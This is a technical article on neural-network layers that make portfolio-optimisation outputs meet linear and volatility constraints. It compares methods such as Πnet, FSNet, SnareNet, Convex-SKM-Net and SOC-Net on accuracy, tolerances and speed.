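| Method | Small, one problem | Small, 1,024 problems | Large, one problem | Large, 1,024 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC3 | 3.3 ms | 3.3 ms | 7.2 ms | 35 ms |
| Πnet | 5.5 ms | 13 ms | 6.3 ms | 280 ms |
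| JAXopt layer | 14 ms | 160 ms | 63 ms | 21.5 s |
| OSQP | 0.6 ms | 619 ms | 60 ms | 62 s |

For one small problem, the ordinary solver was nine times as fast as Πnet and had no gap. Πnet had the advantage on large problems and when solving many problems at once, as in a Monte Carlo simulation.

A developer can also change the number of steps after training. Grontas and colleagues trained a network with 50 steps and ran it with 2, 12, 25, 50 and 100. From 12 steps upward, extra steps reduced the violation without changing the optimality gap, but with only 2 steps the gap changed too. Leaving the layer out of training worsened the gap more. The gap was 2.2% when they added the layer after training and 0.2% when they trained with it for about the same time.

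### FSNet descends on the total violation

Nguyen and Donti's FSNet needs only a formula for each limit, whereas Πnet needs convex limits that split into easy sets. FSNet sums the squared violations of all the equalities and inequalities into one number, φ, then reduces φ with a standard minimisation method, starting from the network's raw output. The training loss is the objective value plus a penalty on how far the correction moves the output, which encourages the network to propose nearly feasible decisions.

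FSNet handles all limits the same way, so stopping early can break equalities too. In the two-asset example, one plain gradient step of the standard size lowers asset 1 from 0.8 to 0.724 and leaves asset 2 at 0.2, so the total falls from 1 to 0.924 before later steps restore it.

Nguyen and Donti's guarantee has three conditions:

- a feasible decision exists;
- φ is smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most some constant L;
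- φ satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, ‖∇φ‖² ≥ 2μφ for some μ > 0, so the slope can't vanish while any violation remains.

Gradient descent with a step size of 1/L then multiplies φ by at most 1 − μ/L at every step. Linear limits satisfy the last two conditions whenever the problem has a solution, although μ may be very small.

The third condition can fail when the feasible set is not convex. For nonnegative weights, the rule "hold at least 5% of an asset or none of it" can be written as x(0.05 − x) ≤ 0. Suppose the client also requires a holding of at least 1%, so that only weights of 5% or more are feasible. If the network proposes 2%, reducing φ lowers the weight, away from 5%, until it reaches the 1% minimum. There the two limits push in opposite directions, and the descent stops at an infeasible weight.

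FSNet's violations were close to zero on problems with 100 variables, and its average gaps were below 0.2% on the convex ones. Nguyen and Donti report that it also worked well on problems that don't meet their assumptions. DC3 sometimes diverged on the non-convex problems because its method for solving nonlinear equalities failed.

### HardNet++ and SnareNet take the same step

HardNet's one-pass formula moves each quantity that breaks its limit to the bound and keeps the others unchanged, which may be impossible when the limits are curved. *SnareNet* (Chu, Boukas and Udell, 2026) gives the example of a point that must lie within 1.5 of both (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The raw output (−1, 0) meets the first limit but breaks the second, because it is 2 away from (1, 0). The formula then requires a point at distance 0 from (−1, 0) and 1.5 from (1, 0). No such point exists, because the only point at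 distance 0 from (−1, 0) is (−1, 0) itself.

SnareNet's solution is to replace the limits with straight-line approximations at the current point, take a cautious step, and repeat. Min and Azizan, with Andrea Goertzen and Kaveh Alim, published a very similar method, HardNet++, in April 2026. Let r list the current violations and let J be the matrix of the limits' slopes. HardNet++ moves the output by

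−J′(JJ′ + εI)⁻¹ r,

where the damping ε keeps the step small and I is the identity matrix. SnareNet's formula looks different, but a standard matrix identity shows that it gives the same step. The damping allows limits with slack to use some of it. It also makes the inverse exist for any number of limits, which removes HardNet's main restriction.

When the limited quantities are squared distances and ε = 1, the first coordinate in the example goes from −1 to −0.588, then −0.515, then −0.503. It approaches the boundary at −0.5 from outside but never reaches it.

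The two methods differ mainly in training and in what their developers proved. SnareNet starts training with loosened limits and gradually tightens them to their real values. Its layer stops when the violation falls below a user-chosen tolerance or after a maximum number of steps. In Chu and colleagues' tests with up to 100 quadratic limits, every SnareNet answer met a tolerance of 0.0001, compared with 80% of DC3's on average.

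HardNet++ has a convergence theorem under which the squared violation shrinks by a constant factor per step. As for FSNet, the theorem requires smoothness and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, but here they apply to half the sum of squared violations. The limits' slopes must also be bounded, and ε must exceed L/2. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition holds if the slopes of the equalities and the broken inequalities are always clearly independent of one another.

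The published test, which steers a simulated vehicle for ten time steps, does not satisfy the theorem's damping condition. Each equation of motion contains the difference between two successive positions, which alone makes L at least 2, so ε would have to exceed 1. The test used 0.3. After 500 corrections, HardNet++'s largest error in the equations of motion was 0.058, compared with zero for DC3, which solves them directly. HardNet++ had better objective values, with an average gap of 1.4% compared with 13.6% for DC3.

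### Where slow progress becomes failure

A correction that works on one problem may be far too slow on another. *Only Project Once* (2026) applied SnareNet to a task with 576 limits on 128 outputs, so the limits cannot all be independent. Each step removed only about 2% of the violation. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction would take about 340 steps, but the test allowed five. About 90% of the violation remained, and all ten training runs diverged.

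Zhu, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Convex-SKM-Net*, added several of these corrections to networks trained for power-grid problems. They tested 1,000 cases of a convex version of the dispatch problem for a 300-node grid, with a tolerance of 0.001.

| Method | Average gap | Cases within tolerance | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSNet | 0.112% | 8.5% | 3.2 s |
| Πnet | 0.106% | 99.2% | 20.9 s |
| Convex-SKM-Net, same network training | 0.098% | 100% | 0.04 s |
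| Ordinary solver | 0 | 100% | 0.41 s |

FSNet and Πnet had almost the same average gap, although FSNet broke a limit in more than 90% of cases. Both were slower than the solver. Zhu and colleagues developed the winning method and chose the step budgets, so the exact ranking is weak evidence. But the test shows that a small gap does not indicate whether an iterative correction has finished.

Convex-SKM-Net replaces each curved limit with a flat boundary that touches or approximates it and has every feasible decision on one side. It then moves the output towards the feasible side of several boundaries at once. Zhu and colleagues prove that no step takes the output further from any feasible decision, including the optimum. Stopping early therefore leaves some violation but never increases the approximation error, measured after the equalities have been met. They also prove convergence for any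 convex limits that can all be met at once, but they prove a constant-factor rate only when some point satisfies every inequality with slack.

An efficient-frontier problem has no such point when its volatility target is too low to achieve, because only the least volatile portfolio is then feasible. Near that portfolio, volatility typically rises with the square of the distance, so the slope of the squared violation shrinks faster than the violation. Plain gradient descent then needs about ten times as many steps to make the violation ten times smaller.

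### Approaching from outside or staying inside

All the corrections described so far start from an infeasible output and approach the limits from outside, so stopping them early leaves the answer infeasible. If a method keeps its decision feasible at every step, stopping early reduces only the quality of the decision.

Bisection is the simplest example of the second kind. It keeps one feasible point and one infeasible point and tests their midpoint. If the midpoint is feasible, it replaces the feasible point; otherwise it replaces the infeasible one. In the two-asset example, suppose the anchor puts 0.5 in each asset. The first midpoint puts 0.65 in asset 1, which is infeasible, so the next midpoint tested puts 0.575 there. The table shows the weight of asset 1 if each method stops after a given number of steps.

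| Steps | Πnet's algorithm | Bisection from the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.59375 |
| 8 | 0.60156 | 0.59961 |

In a $1 billion portfolio, eight steps of Πnet's algorithm leave asset 1 about $1.56 million over its cap, while eight bisections leave it about $390,000 below. If asset 1 has an expected return of 8% and asset 2 of 4%, that shortfall reduces the expected return by about $15,600 a year.

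Bisection needs an anchor for every problem, and a poor anchor can move the output toward a worse solution. But the two approaches can be combined. After eight steps of Πnet's algorithm, moving the result 1.5% of the way to the anchor puts asset 1 exactly at 0.6. Most of the correction then comes from the projection, and only the small final change depends on the anchor.

### What a tolerance means in money

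In a one-billion-dollar portfolio, a tolerance of 0.001 is one million dollars, so an asset class capped at $740 million could hold $741 million and still pass. Grontas and colleagues say that solvers with violations below 10⁻⁵, or $10,000 here, count as highly accurate. SnareNet's strictest tested tolerance, 10⁻¹², would be a tenth of a cent.

The effect of a tolerance also depends on how the developer writes the limit. For a volatility limit of 10%, a tolerance of 0.001 on the volatility allows 10.1%, but the same tolerance on the variance allows a volatility of about 10.5%. In the "at least 5% or none" example, x(0.05 − x) never exceeds 0.000625, so a tolerance of 0.001 accepts every weight the rule forbids. A check should therefore measure violations in units that matter to the user, such as dollars or percentage points.

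A correction that approaches from outside typically stops just beyond each limit that the original answer violated. A final check with no tolerance could therefore reject nearly all of the repaired answers, even though the excess is very small.

### Rounding breaks exact equalities

Computers store most fractions only approximately, so even an exact formula can miss an equality. Adding 0.1 ten times in standard double precision gives 0.9999999999999999, so a check that the total equals 1 fails. Chu and colleagues found that HardNet's formula missed equalities by at most about 10⁻¹³, which is a hundredth of a cent on one billion dollars. Many networks run in single precision, where the closest number below 1 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ away, or $60 on the same billion.

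Rounding the weights for a report or an order causes larger errors. Three equal weights, each rounded to 0.3333, sum to 0.9999 and leave $100,000 uninvested. Computing all the weights but one and giving the remainder to the last asset fixes this, if that asset's limits allow it. If the assets trade only in whole shares, the total will usually miss the target anyway, and the portfolio needs a small cash position.

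### Aiming slightly inside the limit

For an inequality constraint with cap b, if the correction stops only when no violation exceeds t, the developer can set the cap to b − t instead. Any answer that exceeds this tighter cap by at most t still meets the original one, as long as t also covers rounding error.

In the four-asset instance, class A is capped at 0.74, so a tolerance of 0.001 means aiming for 0.739. On one billion dollars, this costs $20,000 a year in expected return. A tolerance of 10⁻⁵ reduces the cost to $200 a year.

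This margin, unlike one applied only in training, needs to cover only the violation that remains after the correction, which the layer can measure. The layer must check that violation, because it may still exceed the margin if the correction always runs 50 steps or stops at a maximum number of steps.

Margins do not work for equalities because the set of points that satisfy an equality has no interior. The layer can instead solve the equalities directly, as DC3 and Πnet do for linear ones, and apply margins only to the inequalities.

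Some inequalities can be satisfied only as equalities, such as the two caps of 0.5 in the fully invested portfolio with overlapping groups. If the developer lowers those caps to 0.499, the weights of the three assets can total at most 0.998, so the problem no longer has a solution.

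## Enforcing a volatility limit

Linear limits have flat boundaries, so the correction a layer must make is the same everywhere along the boundary. A volatility limit, √(x′Qx) ≤ V, has a curved boundary that involves every asset and changes with the covariance matrix Q.

### An ellipsoid that changes with every covariance matrix

For two uncorrelated assets with volatilities of 20% and 10% and a limit of 12%, the portfolios within the limit satisfy 0.04x₁² + 0.01x₂² ≤ 0.0144. This is an ellipse centred on the empty portfolio, reaching 0.6 in the direction of asset 1 and 1.2 in that of asset 2. With more assets it becomes an ellipsoid whose axes lie along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Q. For a volatility limit V, it extends V/√λ from the centre along an axis with eigenvalue λ.

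If the correlation rises from 0 to 0.8, the ellipse tilts and its half-widths change to 0.55 and 2.17. It is now longest in the direction that combines a long position in one asset with a short position in the other. A correction prepared for the original ellipse is therefore wrong for the new one.

A small trade illustrates the coupling. Adding 0.01 to any asset in a class uses up 0.01 of the class cap, whatever else the portfolio holds, but the effect on volatility depends on all the other weights. For example, moving 0.01 from asset 2 to asset 1 raises the volatility of the portfolio (0.7, 0.3) by 0.17 percentage points but barely changes that of (0.2, 0.8).

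Optimisers write the limit as a second-order cone constraint. If Q is factored as F′F, the portfolio's volatility is the length of the vector Fx, and the limit becomes ‖Fx‖ ≤ V. In the uncorrelated example, Fx is (0.2x₁, 0.1x₂). The cone is the set of pairs (t, z) with ‖z‖ ≤ t, and the volatility limit fixes t at V. The general form, ‖Ax + b‖ ≤ c′x + d, also covers limits that loosen as the expected return rises, such as 1.645σ − r′x ≤ L, where σ is the portfolio's volatility and r′x is its expected return. If returns are normal, this limit keeps the loss below L with 95% probability.

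### Moving back towards the least volatile portfolio

Suppose the portfolio in the uncorrelated example must be fully invested. The least volatile choice is (0.2, 0.8), with a volatility of 8.9%. If the network proposes (0.7, 0.3), the volatility is 14.3%, above the 12% limit. The simplest exact repair moves the proposal in a straight line towards the least volatile portfolio, the anchor x₀.

Let α be the share of the step from the anchor to the proposal that the layer keeps. The variance along the line is

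x₀′Qx₀ + 2α x₀′Qd + α² d′Qd, where d = x̂ − x₀.

In the example, the variance is 0.008 + 0.0125α², because the middle term is zero. Setting it equal to 0.0144 gives α = 0.716 and the portfolio (0.558, 0.442), whose volatility is 12%. In general, the layer solves one quadratic equation, which needs a few multiplications and a square root.

The result is a weighted average of the proposal x̂ and the anchor x₀, so αa′x̂ + (1 − α)a′x₀ ≤ b for every linear limit a′x ≤ b that both meet. A layer can therefore first reallocate weights to fix any violations of the asset bounds, budget limit and class caps, and then pull the corrected portfolio towards the anchor. The anchor is the least volatile portfolio that meets the linear limits, so the final portfolio meets all the limits of the efficient-frontier problem, apart from rounding error.

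The least volatile portfolio is also a better anchor than most. If full investment is the only other limit, the optimal portfolios for increasing volatility targets lie on one ray starting from it. So when the network proposes a portfolio that is optimal for too high a target, pulling it toward the anchor until it meets the volatility limit gives exactly the solver's answer. Asset bounds and class caps bend this path, so when they apply, the pull usually misses the optimum.

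*Large-scale portfolio optimization with variational neural annealing* (2025) adds a penalty on excess volatility to its objective. Such a penalty doesn't guarantee that the portfolio meets the volatility limit, because the portfolio that optimises the penalised objective still exceeds the limit slightly.

### Finding the anchor takes a solver

The least volatile portfolio depends on the covariance matrix and the linear limits. Finding it requires solving a quadratic program, which is the first of the two steps that the proxy was supposed to replace.

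The least volatile portfolio does not depend on expected returns or the volatility target, so a simulation that varies only those inputs can solve for it once and reuse it. NeuralEF's training problems each have new volatilities, correlations and limits, so each needs its own solve.

Any other feasible portfolio can serve as the anchor. If the investor may hold cash and no asset has a positive minimum, the empty portfolio works, and the repair multiplies every weight by V/σ. In the example, this turns (0.7, 0.3) into (0.587, 0.251), which leaves 16% of the money uninvested. The new total of 0.838 would meet a minimum of 0.81, as in the four-asset instance, but not a requirement to invest everything.

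A second network could predict the anchor, but the repair would then no longer be guaranteed to produce a feasible portfolio. Suppose the limit is 9% and the network predicts (0.25, 0.75) instead of (0.2, 0.8). That portfolio has a volatility of 9.01%, and every portfolio between it and the proposal is more volatile, so no portfolio on the line between them is feasible. The system can check a predicted anchor by calculating its volatility and testing the linear limits. If the anchor passes, the repair is exact. If it fails, the system needs another anchor, which only a solver can reliably provide.

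### SOC-Net

Oh and colleagues designed SOC-Net to enforce cone limits that change with the input without a solver or an anchor. For limits of the form ‖Ax + b‖ ≤ c′x + d, it works as follows:

1. Calculate both sides of the limit for the raw output, which gives the pair (c′x̂ + d, Ax̂ + b).
2. Find the nearest pair that lies in the cone and that some decision can actually produce.
3. Make the smallest change to x̂ that produces this new pair.

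When decisions can produce every possible pair, step 2 has a simple formula. Otherwise, it requires solving one equation in one unknown, however many assets there are. The layer can stop solving early because it then moves its approximate answer onto the boundary of the limit. The result is less accurate but still feasible, whereas iterative corrections that approach the feasible set from outside can be infeasible if stopped early.

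For a plain volatility limit, the first number in the pair is always V, so step 2 only has to shorten Fx̂ to length V. If no mix of assets is riskless, the only way to do this is to multiply every weight by V/σ. SOC-Net therefore returns (0.587, 0.251), the same portfolio that the pull towards cash gives.

Full investment needs a substitution. A developer can write the last weight as 1 minus the others, which removes the equality from the problem, and apply SOC-Net to the remaining weights. Oh and colleagues' formula for this case then gives

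x₀ + α(x̂ − x₀), where α = √((V² − V_min²) / (σ² − V_min²)).

Here x₀ is the least volatile fully invested portfolio and V_min is its volatility. For the proposal (0.7, 0.3), this again gives α = 0.716 and the same result as the worked repair. Without asset bounds or class caps, finding x₀ doesn't require a solver because it equals Q⁻¹1 divided by the sum of that vector's entries, where 1 is a vector of ones. But x₀ can include short positions. For example, if the two assets have a correlation of 0.8, it is (−0.33, 1.33).

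Asset bounds, class caps and a range for the total cannot be added to the volatility limit because they are not separable from it. Limits are separable only if the combined rank of their coefficients equals the sum of their separate ranks. For n assets with no riskless mix, the volatility limit alone has rank n, the maximum for n weights. Each class cap adds at least 1 to the sum but nothing to the combined rank, so the condition fails. The paper leaves non-separable limits to future work.

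Such a layer can be fast when the condition holds. In their test of spreading force over four contact points, SOC-Net handled 4,096 inputs in 0.18 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while the faster of two cone solvers took about two seconds on one processor core. The largest violation was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ newtons, which is rounding error. The limits in this task separate easily because each contact has its own limit on its own three forces, whereas a portfolio's limits all share the same weights.

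### A polynomial layer that stays inside

In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) start at the centre of the ellipsoid and move outwards. They mention a network that allocates assets under a risk budget as one application, but their tests concern a drone.

Write the ellipsoid as g(x) ≤ 1, where g(x) = (x − c)′P(x − c) and c is the centre. For a volatility limit, c is the empty portfolio and P is Q/V², so g(x) is (σ/V)². The layer consists of a fixed number of blocks, each of which carries out one step:

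x ← x − γ[(x − x̂) + 2μ g(x)ᵏ⁻¹ P(x − c)].

The first term in the bracket moves the portfolio towards the network's proposal, and the second pushes it back towards the centre. The exponent k rises by one with each block. Because g is below 1 inside the ellipsoid, g^k is close to zero for large k except near the boundary, so the later blocks push back mainly there.

Every block returns a feasible portfolio if the settings satisfy

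μ ≥ (√g(x̂) − 1) / (2λ_min) and γ ≤ 1 / (1 + (4k − 2)μλ_max),

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P (if the proposal is already feasible, μ can be zero). To see why, let ρ = √g(x), which is 0 at the centre and 1 on the boundary. After one step, the new value is at most

(1 − γ)ρ − 2γμλ_min ρ²ᵏ⁻¹ + γ√g(x̂).

The condition on γ makes this expression increase with ρ, so it is largest at ρ = 1. The condition on μ keeps this maximum at or below 1. A step from inside the ellipsoid therefore ends inside it, and since the layer starts inside, it never leaves.

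The table shows the result of applying each repair to the proposal (0.7, 0.3), assuming expected returns of 8% and 4% and no return on uninvested money. Only the first repair enforces full investment.

| Repair | Weights | Volatility | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards the least volatile fully invested portfolio | 0.558, 0.442 | 12.0% | 6.23% |
| SOC-Net, volatility limit only | 0.587, 0.251 | 12.0% | 5.70% |
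| Polynomial layer, 1 block | 0.395, 0.169 | 8.1% | 3.84% |
| Polynomial layer, 10 blocks | 0.542, 0.256 | 11.1% | 5.36% |
| Nearest portfolio within the limit | 0.583, 0.286 | 12.0% | 5.80% |

As the number of blocks grows, the result approaches the nearest portfolio within the limit. The layer can also calculate in advance the maximum distance between the two. In this example, the distance after ten blocks is guaranteed to be at most 0.26 and is actually 0.05. On about 740 infeasible drone commands, Findeisen and colleagues likewise found that, after ten blocks, the guaranteed bound averaged 0.4 m/s² and the actual distance averaged 0.1 m/s².

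Progress is much slower for long, thin ellipsoids, which are common in finance because shares tend to move together. Suppose twelve shares each have a volatility of 20% and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is then 13 times the smallest. If a proposal exceeds its limit by the same proportion as in the example, halving the guaranteed distance eventually takes about 32 times as many blocks. In the drone tests, the error shrank slowly even at 100 blocks for commands 50% beyond the boundary.

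A portfolio layer would therefore gain little from the polynomial steps. Multiplying the weights by V/σ reaches the boundary from the same centre in one step, and in the example it gives a higher return than ten polynomial blocks. The polynomial layer is better suited to small devices, because it uses only additions and multiplications once its settings are chosen. Its feasibility guarantee also held in simulation before the drone's network was trained. No filtered flight hit a wall, although none reached its goal, whereas every unfiltered flight hit a wall.

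The layer can enforce only one ellipsoidal constraint at a time. Substituting for the last weight still keeps the portfolio fully invested, because the fully invested portfolios within a volatility limit also form an ellipsoid, centred on the least volatile of them. The layer cannot also enforce asset bounds or class caps, and Findeisen and colleagues have not yet extended the method to several overlapping ellipsoids.

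### Adding the class caps with an iterative correction

Πnet and Convex-SKM-Net can enforce a volatility limit together with any linear limits, but only to within a tolerance. For Πnet, a developer adds the list Fx to the totals the layer already tracks. One of the two sets keeps Fx consistent with the weights, and the other limits its Euclidean norm to V.

Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on randomly generated problems with a linear objective, linear equations and one second-order cone. The number of decision variables and the dimension of the cone were both 25 in the small problems and 500 in the large ones. Πnet had smaller optimality gaps and constraint violations than a network that used cvxpylayers. The table gives median running times, with SCS as the ordinary solver.

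| Method | Small, one problem | Small, 1,024 problems | Large, one problem | Large, 1,024 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCS, called directly | 0.05 ms | 46 ms | 10.7 ms | 11.0 s |
| SCS through the CVXPY interface | 0.76 ms | 591 ms | 67 ms | 62.7 s |
| cvxpylayers | 8.6 ms | 1.8 s | 2.4 s | 342 s |
| Πnet | 9.1 ms | 23 ms | 12.2 ms | 0.9 s |

Grontas and colleagues write that Πnet is also faster on a single large problem, but this is true only when the user calls SCS through CVXPY. For a batch of small problems, the closest case to a NeuralEF simulation, Πnet was only twice as fast as SCS. Its advantage may be smaller in a portfolio simulation, because the coefficients of the linear equations stayed fixed in each training run. In a portfolio simulation, F changes with every covariance matrix, so the layer would have to prepare its matrix calculations again each time.

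Convex-SKM-Net's flat substitute for the volatility limit at the current portfolio w is

(Qw)′x / σ(w) ≤ V.

The quantity (Qw)′x is the covariance between the portfolios w and x, which cannot exceed the product of their volatilities. Every portfolio x within the volatility limit therefore also meets the flat limit. For the proposal (0.7, 0.3), the flat limit is 0.196x₁ + 0.021x₂ ≤ 0.12. A fully invested portfolio can then hold at most 0.567 in asset 1, and holding that much gives a volatility of 12.14%. A new flat limit drawn at that portfolio reduces the volatility to 12.001%.

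Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods on planning a quadrotor's flight, a task with linear equations and many cone constraints. They ran 1,000 tests for each planning length and gave Πnet 400 steps, the smallest number they tried that brought every answer within a tolerance of 0.001.

| Planning steps | Convex-SKM-Net, gap and time | Πnet, gap and time | Solver's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19%, 0.9 ms | 0.13%, 76 ms | 5.0 ms |
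| 40 | 0.24%, 1.1 ms | 0.57%, 153 ms | 10.0 ms |
| 80 | 0.16%, 3.1 ms | 0.23%, 304 ms | 20.5 ms |

Convex-SKM-Net was five to nine times as fast as the solver, while Πnet was about 15 times slower. The comparison timed single problems, which put Πnet at a disadvantage, and Zhu and colleagues were testing their own method. The difference was smaller on another benchmark, with 100 curved limits and 50 equations, where Convex-SKM-Net took 2.5 milliseconds and Πnet took 6.1, with average gaps of 0.012% and 0.040% respectively. Neither group tested a portfolio with a volatility limit, so it is unclear how many steps either method would need for one. A single curved limit should be easier than hundreds, but highly correlated assets could slow either method down.

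### When no portfolio meets the limit

If the limit in the two-asset example is 8%, no fully invested portfolio can meet it, because the least volatile one has a volatility of 8.9%. Oh et al., Grontas et al. and Zhu et al. all assume that a feasible decision exists, so their guarantees do not apply. In SOC-Net's formula for full investment, the number under the square root becomes negative. Convex-SKM-Net reports that the remaining violation is above the tolerance, but it would report the same if a feasible problem needed more steps.

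Chatigny and colleagues use a soft target, which avoids this because it permits the 8.9% portfolio. To enforce a soft target, the pull towards the least volatile portfolio needs one extra rule, which sets α to zero and returns the anchor when V_min is at or above V.

When V is out of reach, a soft target therefore gives the lowest attainable volatility but doesn't guarantee any particular level of risk. Someone with a legal or contractual volatility ceiling of 8% would have to loosen another limit instead, for example by holding 11% of the money in cash.

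The promise is also hard to check. If a portfolio has a volatility of 9% and the target is 8%, we need to know V_min, the lowest volatility the constraints allow, to tell whether the portfolio is a violation or the best available. A quick test can rule out some unattainable targets. If at least a share B of the money must be invested, V_min is at least B divided by the square root of the sum of all the entries of Q⁻¹, where Q is the covariance matrix. No portfolio can meet a target below that number, even with short positions. Asset bounds and class caps may still make a higher target unattainable.

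Targets just above V_min are attainable but allow only a narrow range of weights. At a limit of 9%, the weight of asset 1 must lie between 0.155 and 0.245, and correcting a typical error in the proposal means moving it almost all the way to the anchor.

### Computed and realised volatility

All these layers calculate volatility from the covariance matrix they are given, so the result is only as accurate as that matrix. If the first asset's true volatility is 25% instead of 20%, the repaired portfolio (0.558, 0.442) has a volatility of 14.6%, although the layer calculates 12% from the matrix it was given. This problem does not arise in a simulation that draws the covariance matrix itself, because the matrix is correct by construction. When an investor estimates the matrix from past returns, the resulting error in volatility can be far larger than any violation a layer leaves.

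Optimisation makes the error worse because it favours assets whose risk the estimate happens to understate. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) notes that Richard Michaud called mean-variance optimisation an "error-maximiser" in 1989. The size of the effect depends mainly on q, the number of assets divided by the number of past observations. *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* (2009) considers large portfolios with the lowest risk for a given return. If returns are independent and their distribution never changes, the computed volatility is √(1 − q) times the true minimum, and the realised volatility is 1/√(1 − q) times that minimum. Realised volatility is therefore 1/(1 − q) times the computed figure. *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016) gives the equivalent result for variances, with the computed variance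 equal to (1 − q)² times the realised variance.

In theory, with 250 daily returns, a portfolio with a computed volatility of 12% would have a realised volatility of about 12.6% for 12 assets, 15% for 50 and 20% for 100. *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization II* compares the theory with real data on 406 assets and 654 observations. The predicted ratio of realised to computed volatility was 2.6, and the actual ratio was about 3.

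In real markets, realised variances often exceed the theoretical benchmark by a factor of ten, according to Bongiorno, Manolakis and Mantegna (2025) in *End-to-End Large Portfolio Optimization for Variance Minimization with Neural Networks*. They suggest that this happens because volatilities and correlations change over time and extreme returns are more common than a normal distribution implies. Using more history reduces the random error but brings in data from periods that no longer resemble the present. Limits on the weights seem to help. Bongiorno and colleagues cite studies in which the plain estimate often did about as well as more sophisticated ones when short positions were not allowed.

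Better estimates can remove most of the average bias without making individual forecasts reliable. *Do Econophysics-Inspired Inputs Improve Neural Covariance Forecasting?* (2026) tests several methods on shares in the Dow Jones index over 231 days. For portfolios built with PINC, a neural forecaster, predicted variance was 1.03 times realised variance on average, but the correlation between predicted and realised volatility was only 0.62. The plain estimate predicted too much risk in that period, so the bias is not always in the same direction.

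An error that scales all volatilities by the same factor is particularly easy to miss. *Exploiting Common Volatility Dynamics in High-Dimensional Portfolio Selection* (2026) points out that it leaves the weights of the least volatile portfolio unchanged. But whether a portfolio meets a volatility limit depends on the level of volatility. If every asset turns out to be 25% more volatile than estimated, as might happen in a crisis, a portfolio with an estimated volatility at the 12% limit has an actual volatility of 15%.

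An investor can allow for the predictable part of the error by lowering the limit before running the proxy. *Second Order Risk* (2009) divides the computed volatility by 1 − q, where q is the number of assets divided by the number of days, and in its simulations the corrected forecast matched the realised risk on average. For 100 assets and 250 days, keeping realised volatility to 12% then requires a computed limit of 7.2%. If no portfolio has a computed volatility that low, a soft target would return the least volatile portfolio, whose realised volatility could still exceed 12%.

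## How often limits were broken in tests

NeuralEF has no layer that enforces its class caps or volatility limit, so its tests show how often a network trained by imitation breaks limits when nothing corrects its output. Chatigny and colleagues, who published the results in 2023, drew 990,000 test problems from the same ranges as the training data and deliberately made the set hard. About 84% of the problems have at least two almost equal inputs, to target the regions where the best portfolio jumps. More than a quarter have twelve assets, the maximum.

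The table gives the share of answers that met each kind of limit, first in ordinary single precision and then in half precision, a faster 16-bit number format.

| Assets | Share of test problems | Class caps met | Volatility limit met | Class caps met, half precision | Volatility limit met, half precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 100% | 98.4% | 97.6% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 93.9% | 95.1% | 90.9% | 81.7% |
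| 4 | 2.6% | 90.2% | 90.8% | 87.6% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 89.4% | 87.4% | 86.6% | 79.7% |
| 6 | 6.8% | 88.7% | 82.1% | 85.6% | 80.1% |
| 7 | 6.9% | 85.2% | 80.5% | 82.3% | 80.3% |
| 8 | 10.3% | 83.3% | 71.7% | 84.8% | 76.5% |
| 9 | 10.4% | 87.1% | 69.4% | 83.6% | 77.2% |
| 10 | 13.8% | 83.0% | 67.4% | 83.7% | 79.3% |
| 11 | 13.9% | 81.9% | 70.3% | 83.2% | 81.7% |
| 12 | 27.7% | 84.0% | 70.8% | 83.2% | 79.5% |
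| All, weighted | 100% | 85.2% | 73.9% | 84.3% | 79.7% |

The paper gives no overall figures. The last row multiplies each rate by that size's share of the problems and adds up the results. In single precision, from two assets to twelve, the sums are:

- class caps: 2.52 + 2.40 + 2.31 + 2.33 + 6.06 + 5.86 + 8.62 + 9.04 + 11.48 + 11.35 + 23.23 = 85.2%;
- volatility limit: 2.48 + 2.43 + 2.32 + 2.28 + 5.61 + 5.54 + 7.42 + 7.20 + 9.32 + 9.73 + 19.57 = 73.9%.

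About 15% of answers therefore broke a class cap and 26% broke the volatility limit. Some may have broken both, so the share that broke at least one is between 26% and 41%. These figures depend on the mix of problems. With equal numbers of problems of each size, 19.6% of answers would have broken the volatility limit.

The perfect score on class caps for two assets is probably due to NeuralEF's clipping step, which enforces the maximum on each asset. If the two assets belong to different classes, each class cap is just a maximum on one asset.

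### Many breaches, small errors

Chatigny and colleagues also report that the absolute weight errors summed to at most 0.01 in about 98% of problems. Both results can be true because even a tiny error breaks an active limit about half the time. For example, a class with a weight of 0.7401 breaks a cap of 0.74, although the excess is only $100,000 in a $1 billion portfolio. Chatigny and colleagues state no tolerance for either kind of limit, and they acknowledge that these measures are very sensitive to slight deviations.

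The volatility test is even stricter when the target is unattainable, because the effective limit is then V_min. If the least volatile portfolio is unique, any other portfolio that meets the linear limits fails, however close it is. The paper's breach rate includes both these problems and those with attainable targets, so it is hard to interpret.

The size of the breaches is also hard to tell, because the volatility-error columns in the paper's table are identical to the return-error columns. The half-precision table has the same fault. The weight errors give only a rough bound, because NeuralEF's range appears to include assets with volatilities of up to 200%. With such assets, weight errors that sum to 0.01 could put the portfolio up to 2 percentage points over its limit.

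The averages in the table are suspect too. For three assets, the average absolute weight error is about 0.00000004, yet 5% of the errors are above 0.015. Those errors alone would make the average at least 0.00075. For returns, the mean squared error equals the square of the mean absolute error in every row, apart from rounding. That can happen only if all the errors have the same size, so each average may come from a single problem.

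The quantiles look more plausible, though they conflict with the 98% figure. The 95% quantile of the weight error ranges from 0.012 to 0.022, so more than 5% of problems had a total error above 0.01. The most extreme quantile, 99.997%, ranges from 0.105 to 0.230. Only about eight test problems lie beyond it for twelve assets, and fewer than one for two assets, so these figures mostly reflect the few largest errors that happened to occur.

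### The problems with the largest errors

The paper reports that none of the roughly 2% of test problems with a total weight error above 0.01 broke the volatility limit, and only 8% of them broke a class cap. This is surprising because that group contains about 20,000 problems, and at the overall rate some 5,200 of them would have broken the volatility limit.

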